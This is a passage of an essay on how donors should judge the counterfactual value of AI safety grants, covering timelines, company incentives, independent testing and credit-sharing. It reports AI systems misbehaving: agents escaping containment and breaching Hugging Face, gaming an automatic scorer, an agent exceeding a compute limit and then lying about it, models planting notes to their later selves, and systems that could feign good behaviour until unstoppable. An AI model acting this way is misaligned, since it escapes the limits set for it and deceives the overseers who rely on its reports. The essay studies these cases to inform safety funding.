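Christiano, writing for himself, agreed that OpenAI wasn't yet investing much in alignment and that adding a group usually makes coordination harder, but he thought a well-intentioned group was nearly as likely to improve coordination as to worsen it. He asked what Musk should have done if he believed Google and DeepMind were likely to act destructively, since leaving AI to them would also have been a risk. Christiano expected OpenAI's openness to matter little, because access to computers and researchers would limit newcomers more than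 access to research results from 2017.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, added that Open Philanthropy's endorsement was probably more valuable to OpenAI than the grant money. It signalled to people worried about AI that OpenAI was a good place to work. This may be his most important point. One later supporter of the grant guessed that people from the effective altruism movement who worked at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. By comparison, the effect of the $30m was tiny. The same supporter thought most of them would have worked there without the grant and that their presence had probably done good on balance.

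Hoffman feared that OpenAI might become a leader in the race, and it did, though he thought this the less likely case. He also predicted that safety groups would run out of money, but donors now expect to give them hundreds of times what the whole field spent in 2016. OpenAI's lead doesn't show that donors caused the race, because, as Hoffman conceded in the comments, its researchers would presumably have done AI research somewhere else without it. The evidence doesn't support assuming either that capabilities research elsewhere would have gone much more slowly or that it would have gone just as fast, so we can't blame donors for the whole race or excuse them completely.

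### Why the record can't show what industry would have done

Suppose a company has ten safety researchers. It would have hired three of them without donors. Donors paid to train another three, and the company hired the last four because the first six had proved useful. Someone who sees all ten on the company's payroll may conclude that industry would have done the work anyway, even though seven of the hires depended on donors.

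Donors can make the opposite mistake. In the example, a foundation that trained three researchers might claim all ten, although the company paid their salaries and supplied their models. When a result needs both a donor and a company, each can truthfully say it wouldn't have happened without them. Their counterfactual impacts then add up to twice the result, so we can't work out the donor's share by subtracting the company's.

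Comparing companies gives a little evidence that donors mattered. In Farquhar's count for 2016, all of industry's safety researchers were at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain, and each of these companies had people who worked closely with the donor-funded safety community. Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, which had no safety researchers in the count, were larger businesses than OpenAI but probably had weaker ties to that community. However, DeepMind and OpenAI were also trying to build AGI, which would have given them a reason to think about its dangers even without donors.

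The recent growth in conference papers, most of which have no known tie to the safety field, is better evidence of what academics do by default. But academics without such ties may still build on RLHF or on interpretability methods that donors helped fund. Counting ties to organisations misses this influence, much as economists missed half of the NIH's effect on patents when they looked only at the disease a grant was for. Someone could trace the citations in these papers back to donor-funded work, as Azoulay and colleagues did with patents.

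The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition could also provide evidence if a researcher found out how many of the losing finalists went on to study AI safety. There were only about 40 of them, so the answer would be rough, and their proposals were probably weaker than the winners'. A large donor could get better evidence now by choosing at random among applications that it rates about equally, then following the applicants it funded and those it didn't.

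A company's team of ten researchers makes another grant for the same work less valuable today, regardless of who caused the team to exist. But a donor needs to consider the cause when predicting whether companies will take up a new subject. If companies began to study interpretability only after donors had supported the people who developed it, their work on it is poor evidence that they will take up the next neglected problem unprompted.

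## Will others do the work in time?

Companies and universities may start working on a neglected problem without a donor's help but finish too late. A donor therefore has to forecast both whether and when they will finish.

Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a discovery moves information from a later date to an earlier one, so its value is what the world gains by having the information sooner. Häggström's *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014) recounts that Bostrom introduced the idea with a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner could have done something important and didn't. If someone else would soon have found the same proof, the winner has given the world very little. Bostrom made an exception for results that people use immediately or that lead to further urgent work.

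Safety research can be that kind of exception. Suppose a method for catching deception in AI models would arrive at the end of 2030 without a certain grant and at the end of 2028 with it, and that somebody eventually builds a system that needs the method. If they build it before the end of 2028, the method comes too late either way. If they build it in 2029 or 2030, the method is ready in time only with the grant. If they build it later, others would have finished the method in time anyway, and the grant only makes it available two years earlier.

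In the earlier model, having a result in time was worth 100 and having it sooner was worth 10. With those values, the grant's worth depends on when the donor expects the dangerous system:

| Donor's forecast | By end of 2028 | 2029–2030 | Later | Value of grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very soon | 80% | 10% | 10% | 11 |
| Fairly soon | 20% | 30% | 50% | 35 |
| Far off | 2% | 3% | 95% | 12.5 |

The donor with the middle forecast has the best reason to give. Believing that powerful AI is close doesn't by itself make a grant more valuable, because the project also has to finish before that AI arrives.

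Häggström, a mathematician, found a puzzle in Bostrom's definition. Two of his friends proved Parisi's conjecture and announced it on the same day as another team. Suppose the proof would have taken ten more years if neither team had worked on it. Each team's work was then worthless by Bostrom's measure, because the other team would have produced the proof that day anyway. Yet together they brought the proof forward by ten years. The puzzle matters less to a donor, who has to choose before anyone knows the results. If each team has an independent 50% chance of success, funding both gives a 75% chance that at least one succeeds, so the second grant adds 25 percentage points even though it may turn out to be unnecessary.

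### What to do early and what to leave

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord's main reason for delaying the work is "nearsightedness", the difficulty of foreseeing which work will be useful. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may learn afterwards that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done her work anyway. People who start later know more about the danger and have better tools.

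Other kinds of work are more valuable if they come early. A change of direction saves more effort the sooner it happens. Skills and well-run organisations are useful for longer if they are built early. Ord thought an hour spent persuading people to join a field could lead to a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so extra money near the deadline can pay for more researchers, but they still can't finish the second step before the first.

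Ord thought it quite plausible that research on a specific problem in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work that built or steered the field was worth ten times as much. At the time, surveys of experts suggested that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. He made an exception for early research that helped a field grow, for instance by making it respectable enough for academics to join. On this reasoning, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* may have done more good by attracting researchers than by proposing solutions.

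He was least certain about the order in which things would happen. The business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most, which hardly mattered when the deadline seemed decades away but matter a great deal if it may be only a couple of years away.

### Why the early case deserves extra weight

Ord later added a note crediting Cotton-Barratt with another reason to do direct research early. If powerful AI arrives soon, others will have done less research by then, so each extra piece of work is more valuable.

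Cotton-Barratt suspected that researchers would neglect the case where AI comes soon, partly because people hate to look silly. If that case has a 1% chance, then in most of the other 99% of cases, anyone who spent twenty years preparing for it will seem to have worried about something that was never going to happen. He also thought it would be dangerous to overdo such work, because if AI didn't arrive early, people might stop listening to warnings about the later, more likely case.

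An example shows how much weight the early case can deserve. Suppose there is a 30% chance that powerful AI will arrive at the end of 2027 and a 70% chance that it will arrive at the end of 2036. The number of technical safety researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025. If the field has always doubled every three years and continues to do so, its total work to date also doubles every three years. The two dates are nine years apart, or three doublings, so the field will have done eight times as much work by the later date.

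With logarithmic returns, the value of a little extra research is proportional to the probability of the case it helps with, divided by the total work done by then. If we count the total by the end of 2027 as 1, we get:

early case: 0.3 ÷ 1 = 0.3

late case: 0.7 ÷ 8 = 0.0875

Research aimed at the early case is about 3.4 times as valuable as research aimed at the late case, even though the early case is less than half as likely. The two would be equally valuable if the early case had a probability of about 11%.

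The answer changes for grants that help the field grow. A training programme whose graduates train others might contribute eight times as much by 2036 as by 2027. Its value would then be 0.7 in the late case, more than twice its value in the early case. Few programmes compound that well, but training for the late case is worth more than direct research for the early case if each year of training leads to more than 3.4 years of later research.

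The example assumes that extra work can still help by the end of 2027. If a method needs three successive steps that take a year each, it can't be ready by then, however neglected it is.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* used a more detailed model to choose a spending schedule and concluded that funders should probably be spending more now. A single schedule suits someone who controls the whole field's budget, but a donor who controls only part of it must also guess how much the others will spend and when. If each donor saves money because the others seem to be spending enough, they may all spend too little.

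### From twenty years to one

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. He gave little weight to surveys of experts because he believed they were mostly answering off the cuff.

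Ten years later, some forecasters expect a large part of that change within months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published forecasts in November for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They mean that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

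Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an effect that large by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model. The forecasters were right to change their minds, but their forecast moved a long way in three months and could move again.

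In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argued against relying on any narrow range of dates, because well-informed people disagree so much. His median for transformative AI was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years. He hadn't seen METR's estimate, but his argument about disagreement doesn't depend on any one piece of evidence.

In the two-date example, these forecasts lead to opposite conclusions about direct research. Ord's interval implies a chance of less than 10% by the end of 2027, which is below the 11% at which the two cases tie. If his figure is 5%, direct research for the late case is 2.4 times as valuable as research for the early case. If the early case has a 50% chance, which is closer to Lifland and colleagues' view, research for the early case is eight times as valuable. The comparison is rough because Ord and Lifland's group were forecasting slightly different things.

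Karnofsky's decision to start in 2016 looks good on either forecast. The field had at least ten years to grow, and he didn't have to wait for proof that the danger was near. Ord gives the similar example of AI governance, which was a new idea when he first heard of it ten years ago and now has hundreds of practitioners. He thinks slow projects such as doctorates, books and new organisations can still be very valuable if AI takes longer than people expect.

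Ord also thinks the people already working on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and started to bet on early arrival. If so, the early-arrival scenario is less neglected than the field's size suggests, which weakens one of the best reasons to give it extra weight. He still rejects waiting until the date is clear, because by then only crude, hurried measures will be possible.

### What can others do in a year?

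Short timelines reduce the work that universities will do by default more than they reduce the work that companies will do. A professor who becomes interested in a safety problem in January 2027 has to find money and students before she can do much. A student who then starts a five-year doctorate will finish in 2032. If powerful AI arrives at the end of 2027, most of the useful academic work will come from people who are already studying the problem.

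Companies already employ researchers and own the best models and computers, so they can move people to a new problem within weeks. But they choose problems that hurt their business. If time is short, companies' priorities will therefore shape even more of the work that others do by default, and subjects that depend on academics will be more neglected than a ten-year forecast would suggest.

This doesn't always make a grant for those subjects more valuable, because the grantee has less time too. Take the earlier grant that was worth 14, where others had an 80% chance of delivering and the grantee had a 50% chance, and suppose those are the odds with ten years left. With one year left, others might have only a 30% chance and the grantee 10%:

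0.1 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10) = 7.3.

The problem has become more neglected, but the grant is worth about half as much. A donor who expects a short timeline should look for grantees who can start immediately, such as an existing team that lacks only computing power.

### If AI systems do the research

Karnofsky's idea from 2013, that more advanced AI would help to solve the hardest safety problems, may soon be tested. If he was right, today's grants could be redundant. Bostrom suggested that philosophers and mathematicians could leave some of their eternal questions to "more competent successors", meaning enhanced humans or machines. A donor could apply the same reasoning to safety. If the field has always doubled every three years, it has done about 3,600 researcher-years of technical work so far. A company that ran 10,000 automated researchers, each as good as a human, for six months would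 add 5,000 researcher-years. A grant for one more human year now would then add very little to the total, and the AI systems might repeat the work in an afternoon.

The opposite view is that automated research makes grants more urgent. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put humanity in an extremely bad position. On this view, some safety research must be done before automated researchers take over the work, because people need a way to tell whether they can trust the results. A system that has learned to please its evaluators could produce safety research that looks convincing but is wrong. Bostrom's advice is consistent with this, since he wanted people to postpone the eternal questions to raise the chance of having competent successors at all.

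Automation also speeds up capabilities research. Using METR's estimate, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If that applied to the whole industry, a safety team that expected to have 17 months before a dangerous model would have 10. Teams whose work AI sped up by the same factor would lose nothing, but teams that depend on slow experiments with people or on negotiations with governments would lose seven months.

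AI systems still need human help with research. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that, by OpenAI's account, high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of its agents' output. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. These limits may not last long if the forecasts for 2027 are right.

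The two positions are compatible because they apply to different grants. A large set of routine experiments whose results anyone can check is a poor use of a donor's money if AI systems can run them cheaply next year. But a method for detecting subtle sabotage in research written by AI has to exist before people rely on that research. Companies have some reason to develop one, but a donor who waits to see whether they do may run out of time to fund an alternative.

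### Effort as a thermostat

Another reason to expect others to act, according to an argument from September 2026, is that safety effort works like a thermostat. When AI systems cause visible trouble, companies, governments and the public become more aware of the risk and put more effort into safety. That effort reduces incidents, people relax, and the effort falls again. Over time it settles at whatever level seems adequate for the trouble people can see.

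This would undermine some grants even if no company had planned to do the same work. (The earlier argument about companies' commercial motives applies only to research they would have paid for anyway.) Suppose that with no safety effort there would be ten visible incidents a year, and that each $10m of spending prevents one. Suppose also that companies spend $40m a year for every incident that still happens. They settle at $80m a year, with two incidents:

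10 − 80/10 = 2, and 2 × $40m = $80m.

A donor now adds $10m a year of equally effective work. Incidents fall, so companies cut their own spending to $72m. The total is $82m, and incidents settle at 1.8:

10 − 82/10 = 1.8, and 1.8 × $40m = $72m.

The donor's $10m has added only $2m.

In general, let a be the amount companies spend per incident and b the number of incidents that each dollar prevents. The share of a grant that survives is

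1 / (1 + ab).

In the example, ab is 4, so a fifth survives. If companies responded half as strongly to incidents, ab would be 2 and a third would survive.

The argument doesn't apply to research that leaves the number of incidents people see unchanged, such as ambitious work on aligning much more powerful systems or ways to verify a treaty. It also has the uncomfortable implication that, if only a frightening incident will persuade governments to agree on a treaty, preventing such incidents could do harm while AI systems are still too weak to take over. On this view, it is better to hold back some control measures until systems are more dangerous, and to fund political advocacy so that governments respond well when an incident comes.

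Holding back safeguards in order to produce a large warning is risky. Nobody knows exactly when AI systems will become able to take over, incidents hurt people, and governments may respond badly. The large warning may also never come, because smaller incidents could prompt companies to fix the problem first.

### What OpenAI did after the break-in

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is the best recent test of whether warnings prompt enough safety effort. The early warnings did not. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late May OpenAI saw models escaping from their isolated environment but let the evaluation continue.

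OpenAI responded much more strongly in July. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down a service it used for training and later restored it with restrictions. The Next Web reports that reinforcement learning on OpenAI's newest models intended for release stopped for two weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI moved a model called Astra to more secure systems after early evidence that it might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns.

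The slowdown was limited. In the week after 7 August, the computing power OpenAI gave to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, but it rose by 17.2% for other classes. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was releasing Astra by early September.

Other changes lasted longer. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had begun rewriting its safety framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. By 18 November, the company was monitoring most uses of its models, including every internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

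OpenAI gave the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for the change. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that these, along with rapid progress in its research, had "added urgency" to its work on monitoring, alignment and containment. This is good evidence that a visible incident raises safety effort, at least at the company responsible. There is less evidence that effort falls in quiet periods, because fewer than five months have passed and they haven't been quiet. Fortune also reported that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page of a German wiki, and that the company had failed to disclose it.

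The undisclosed incident points to a problem with relying on others to respond when trouble appears. Outsiders can respond only to trouble they hear about, and the company that finds out first has reasons to keep it private.

The response also concentrated on what had visibly gone wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the attack mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies because their tasks were hard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, argued that OpenAI still mistakenly thought the problem was mostly an ordinary one. OpenAI's plans include alignment research, but outsiders can check a two-week pause or a new monitoring system much more easily than progress in understanding why models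 misbehave.

A donor who had paid for better containment in 2025 would have funded work that OpenAI was going to do in 2026 anyway. But OpenAI did much of that work only after the break-in. The donor's money could have gotten it done months earlier, which might have been soon enough to prevent the attack.

### Failures that give no warning

The main weakness in relying on warnings is that some failures may not give any. People respond to the trouble they see, which can be very different from the danger they are in. In Karnofsky's example of a system that tampers with its own reward, early tests may find nothing wrong. A system that deliberately behaved well until nobody could stop it would be worse, since its good behaviour would persuade people to relax. Rohin Shah's optimism depends largely on researchers first catching a weaker system attempting this.

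Even after a real warning, people may not know when to start safety work. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A commenter in *Superintelligence 29*, an online discussion of Bostrom's last chapter, had some sympathy with Ng but pointed out that overcrowding on Mars would be easy to notice, while the moment when technical safety work becomes possible might not be obvious and might come too late. The commenter suggested that sceptics name a test in advance, such as a certain level of human-like performance, and agree to take the problem seriously once an AI system passed it. OpenAI's framework now works a little like this, since evidence that Astra might reach a set threshold led to tighter security, though a threshold helps only if the test can detect the danger.

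A donor can pay for better detection. In the thermostat example, suppose a $10m grant leaves the number of incidents unchanged but brings one more to light each year, so that with no safety effort people would see eleven instead of ten. Companies then settle at $88m a year, because

11 − 88/10 = 2.2, and 2.2 × $40m = $88m.

The grant leads companies to spend $8m more, whereas the grant that prevented incidents led them to spend $8m less.

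Some failures may stay hidden even with better tests. Other researchers are unlikely to work on those in time, which makes a grant more valuable if it succeeds. In the earlier model, a successful grant is worth 91 if others have a 10% chance of solving the problem, compared with 28 for a problem they have an 80% chance of solving. But research on a failure that nobody has observed is harder, because there is little to test a solution against. The grant for the hidden problem is better only if its chance of success is at least about 31% of the other grant's.

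## What does the argument leave out, even when others would do similar work?

The argument so far leaves out who produces a result. This matters little for a mathematical proof, which anyone can check, but it matters more for a safety test, because a company that tests its own model also sells the model and decides who sees the results.

### Who finds a fault, and who hears about it

In April 2025 OpenAI released two models, o3 and o4-mini, with a system card, a document that describes what a model can do and how the company tested it. The card's section on hallucinations, or made-up answers, gives scores on two sets of factual questions, which can't show whether a model lies about what it has done. Apollo Research, a non-profit, tested for that. In one test an agent had 100 credits of computing power and an instruction not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500 and, when an administrator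 asked, claimed to have stayed within the original amount. METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. On a task that involved speeding up a program, it tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs.

OpenAI had invited both groups and printed their findings in its own card, so a company that wants outside checks can get them without a donor's prompting. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are now expanding this kind of work, although people still question how good the science is and how independent the testers are.

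Companies also publish some bad news themselves. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months. In 27 cases, an unreleased model had planted instructions to its later self in summaries of its own work. OpenAI also promised to publish such reports quickly, even before it had explained or fixed the behaviour.

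Disclosure can't help with research that nobody starts. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who called the company's publication review an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. The employee said these staff mostly commented on how a paper would look, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to pass review. This is one anonymous account, and Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also pays for much of the research done outside companies. But the problem may extend beyond company staff, since Strauss and colleagues write that academics who work with AI companies typically need the company's approval to publish.

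A simple example shows why a second test can be worth funding. Suppose a company finds 80% of the serious faults in its models and publishes 60% of those it finds. The public then hears about 48% of the faults. A donor pays an outside group that finds half of all faults, independently of the company, and publishes everything. The share of faults that somebody finds rises from 80% to 90%, but the share the public hears about rises much more:

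1 − (1 − 0.48) × (1 − 0.5) = 74%.

A donor who considered only whether someone would find the faults would miss most of the benefit.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, with more independence than outside groups usually have. They found that the agents worked out how to cheat on their test within hours, then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept the results (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

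The investigators couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They relied heavily on another OpenAI model to review the transcripts, though that model had played a small part in the attack. One of the AI-written summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. Critics objected that OpenAI could remove material from the report and decline to invite the group next time.

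In OpenAI's defence, it had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice when they needed more data. METR also said that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. Without the visit, the public would have had only OpenAI's account.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) explains that researchers who test models without an invitation lack legal protection and have no established way to report what they find. Many therefore keep quiet, or tell one developer about a flaw that affects several. The paper proposes a standard report form, legal terms that protect honest researchers, and a centre that passes each report to every company affected. No single company has much reason to pay for such a centre, since its rivals would benefit as much as it would. A donor who funded one would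 therefore be unlikely to displace another funder.

### New people and new methods

The argument also leaves out the possibility that universities and non-profits train the people and try out the methods that companies later use. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, a fund's explanation of why it supports researchers outside industry, argues that companies pay established researchers but do little to train newcomers, and that companies have adopted some methods from smaller groups. The fund has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it names no methods and gives no figures.

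OpenAI's system card provides an example that the fund could have used. OpenAI used StrongReject, a test that academics had developed, to measure how well o3 resisted attempts to get around its safeguards. Without it, OpenAI might have built its own test, so the academics may have saved it some money. But outsiders can run a public test on several companies' models and compare the results, which they couldn't do with a private one.

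New lines of research also start inside companies. Researchers at Anthropic pioneered model organisms, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wrote the 2017 paper on RLHF. The fund lists adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to fool a model, among the subjects that companies "largely neglect", yet robustness was the third-largest category in Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers. A donor should therefore check any claim that only outsiders will explore a subject.

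The evidence on training is better. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that it is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Many people evidently want to do this work and can't get a place. Some rejected applicants will find another way in, just as scientists who lost an NIH grant mostly went on publishing, so a new place adds less than one researcher to the field. It probably still adds more than a research grant used to hire someone away from another safety group.

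Outside research is also less varied than its supporters suggest. Most non-profits in the field depend on a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, and many researchers in the San Francisco area have close friends or partners at the companies or at other safety groups. Transformer cites a paper that compares research on scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals) with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago. The paper treats the danger as serious but warns that a close-knit group who expect AI to go rogue may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods.

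The usual defence is speed. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months in frontier AI is like three years elsewhere. Working with people one already knows is also easier. These reasons explain why the community became insular, but they don't make its results more reliable. The criticism applies much less to universities, since most of this year's conference papers on safety have no known tie to the field's organisations.

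Insularity reduces the benefit of a second test. In the earlier example, suppose the outside group thinks so much like the company that it finds only faults the company also found. The share of faults that anyone finds then stays at 80%. The public still hears about 68% of the faults instead of 48%, because the group publishes everything it finds. A donor who wants to find the faults the company misses has to fund people who would look elsewhere, and they may not belong to the groups she already knows.

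### When a field is small for a reason

The case for funding neglected fields assumes that an extra dollar does more good in a field with less funding. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* explains how this could be false. If all donors had the same goals and information, they would move money to wherever it did the most good, until an extra dollar did equally well in every funded field. Among funded fields, the amount of funding would then not predict how much good an extra dollar would do, and a field would have no funding only if even the first dollar would do less good there.

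Real donors differ, but some of them know things that others don't. Suppose a donor can see part of a field's promise, k, but not the rest, u. With a budget of R, an extra dollar is worth

(k + u) / R.

Suppose two fields look equally promising, with k at 10, but one has $10m and the other has $1m. If u is zero for both, a dollar is worth 10/10 = 1 in the large field and 10/1 = 10 in the small one. But if other donors have avoided the small field because they know that its u is −9, a dollar there is worth (10 − 9)/1 = 1, the same as in the large field.

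A neglected field is a safer choice when others neglect it for reasons unrelated to its promise. Companies neglect multi-agent safety largely because they wouldn't pay for most of the harm, which is weak evidence about whether the research would work. MIRI's retreat from agent foundations is more worrying, since MIRI wanted the research to succeed. When a large safety donor hasn't funded a proposal, a smaller donor should ask whether the large one looked at it. Coefficient Giving, for example, is short of staff time and may never have done so.

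A field can also be too small for an extra dollar to do much. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius (2020) at first saw it as an advantage that almost nobody was working on the welfare of fish used as bait, but changed his mind when he considered what starting would require. The first people in a field have no earlier work to build on and probably need to found an organisation in which everyone is a beginner. Similarly, a new group that tests AI models needs secure computers, legal agreements and trained staff before it can run its first test.

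Some work produces nearly all its value only when it is finished. *Against neglectedness* gives the examples of eliminating a disease and making advanced AI safe, if an almost-right solution would still be disastrous. In such cases, work on the easy parts is worth no more than work on the hard ones, because the result needs both. Feng argues that returns in most fields follow an S-shaped curve, rising at first and falling later. His main example is solar power. Investment in renewable energy, most of it in solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar still supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. Further investment still lowers costs for everyone who builds solar panels later. In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, the philosopher Antonin Broi similarly criticizes research in effective altruism for assuming diminishing returns and so tending to undervalue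 reforms of large institutions. A campaign for a new law may achieve nothing until it has a majority.

Defenders reply that much of this criticism targets informal versions of the framework (*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*). If returns increase, the three ratios still multiply to the right answer, because the field then has higher tractability. That is correct, but it doesn't justify the shortcut of judging a field by its size.

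A better defence is that donors seldom know where the threshold is. When a problem's difficulty is unknown, the expected returns can diminish even though the result arrives all at once. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns may increase when a field is very small, but thinks this is more common within a single organisation. AI safety as a whole, with more than 600 technical researchers, is probably past that stage, though some of its smaller branches may not be.

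A reply to *Against neglectedness* also suggests counting money and people separately, with a field's effective resources given by

√(money × people).

Suppose money rises 3.5-fold, as donors expect for 2026, while the number of people stays the same. With logarithmic returns to effective resources, an extra dollar is worth 3.5 times less than before, but the value of an extra researcher doesn't change. A field can therefore be crowded for a donor who offers only money but not for one who pays to train new people.

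### If every donor waits for another

Donors also have to predict one another. Suppose two donors have $1m each. A group that tests AI models needs $1m, and its work would be worth 10. Each donor also has a project of her own that costs $1m and is worth 4. If each believes there is a 70% chance that the other will pay for the testing, she values her own grant to it at only

0.3 × 10 = 3.

Both therefore choose their own projects, and the world gets 8. If one had funded the testing and the other her own project, the world would have got 14.

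More accurate forecasts only partly fix this. Suppose each donor pays for the testing 60% of the time and knows that the other does the same. A grant for testing is then worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, the same as her own project, so neither has a reason to change. But if they decide independently, there is a 16% chance that nobody pays for the testing and a 36% chance that both do, which wastes $1m. Agreeing by phone on who will pay would work better than any forecast.

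Small donors may assume that Coefficient Giving will pay for anything good, while its staff assume that a small, promising proposal will easily find money elsewhere. The proposal may then go unfunded, even though both would have been glad to fund it.

Donors who do talk still have to decide how to share the credit. The plain counterfactual method compares what happened with what would have happened without each donor. In the example, if either donor had been absent, the other could have paid for the testing, and the world would have got 10 instead of 14. Each donor's counterfactual impact is therefore 4, and the two add up to 8, although the donors together achieved 14. When a result needs both a donor and a company, the method gives each of them full credit, so their combined credit is more than the result.

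The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoids both problems. It takes every order in which the parties could join, works out how much each one adds on joining, and averages the results. For the two donors, that gives:

| Order | First donor adds | Second donor adds |
|---|---|---|
| First donor, then second | 10 | 4 |
| Second donor, then first | 4 | 10 |
| Average | 7 | 7 |

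The values add up to 14, because Shapley values always sum to the total. The donor who pays for her own smaller project gets as much credit as the one who pays for the testing, so both have less reason to compete for the grant that looks best. When a donor and a company each supply something essential, each gets half the credit.

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* argues that people who are cooperating should always use Shapley values. In a second example, two donors can each spend $1m on separate projects worth 8 apiece, or combine their money for one $2m project worth 12. If each expects the other to join, each compares the joint project's full 12 with the 8 from her own project and joins, so the world gets 12 instead of 16. If they used Shapley values, each would compare her half share of the joint project, 6, with 8, and both would fund their separate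 projects.

The main objection to Shapley values concerns decisions that other people have already made. Suppose the other donor has irreversibly paid $1m into the joint project. Joining now leads to 12, and staying out leads to 8. A donor who still compared her half share of 6 with 8 would stay out and make the world worse. Supporters of Shapley values answer that this misapplies the method. They treat an irreversible payment as part of the circumstances, and when only one decision is left, the Shapley value is the same as the plain counterfactual.

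That answer works, but it requires a donor to know which decisions are still open. Large donors make grants every year and watch what the others do, so few of their decisions are completely closed. A donor who always lets somebody else pay first may save money this year but teach the others to wait next year. To choose a grant, a donor usually only needs to talk to the others and then compare what would happen with and without the donor's own money. Shapley values are more useful afterwards, for judging how much each donor contributed.

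### Ranking three proposals

Suppose three groups each ask a donor for $1m. One wants to improve RLHF. Another wants to test released AI models independently and publish the results. The third wants to develop a theory of multi-agent safety, to predict when AI systems with different owners will do harm together. Using the weak form of the argument, with 100 for a result that would otherwise come too late, 10 for one that only comes sooner, and no displacement, the proposals might compare like this:

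| Proposal | Chance others deliver in time | Chance the grantee succeeds | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving RLHF | 95% | 50% | 7 |
| Independent testing | 50% | 50% | 27.5 |
| Multi-agent theory | 15% | 15% | 13 |

The chances are assumptions, but their order fits companies' publication records, which include a great deal on human feedback and very little on multi-agent safety. Even if the grantee were certain to succeed, the RLHF grant would be worth only 14.5. Displacement would lower its value further, because a company could use the results directly.

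The score for testing assumes that only tests by people who are free to publish count as the same work. A donor who also counted a company's own tests might raise the 50% to 95%, which would make the grant worth no more than the one for RLHF. The new audit laws could also raise the figure. If they raised it to 80%, the testing grant would be worth 14, about the same as the theory grant. An audit that stays private would change the figure much less. The group can start without an invitation because the models are already on sale, though it may need legal advice.

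Multi-agent theory is the most neglected of the three but comes second, because a small group working on a hard problem will probably fail. It would come first if the donor thought the group had a better than 32% chance of success, or if she thought a solution was slightly more than twice as valuable as the other two results. A donor who shares Critch's view of how AI is most likely to cause human extinction could easily value a solution that highly.
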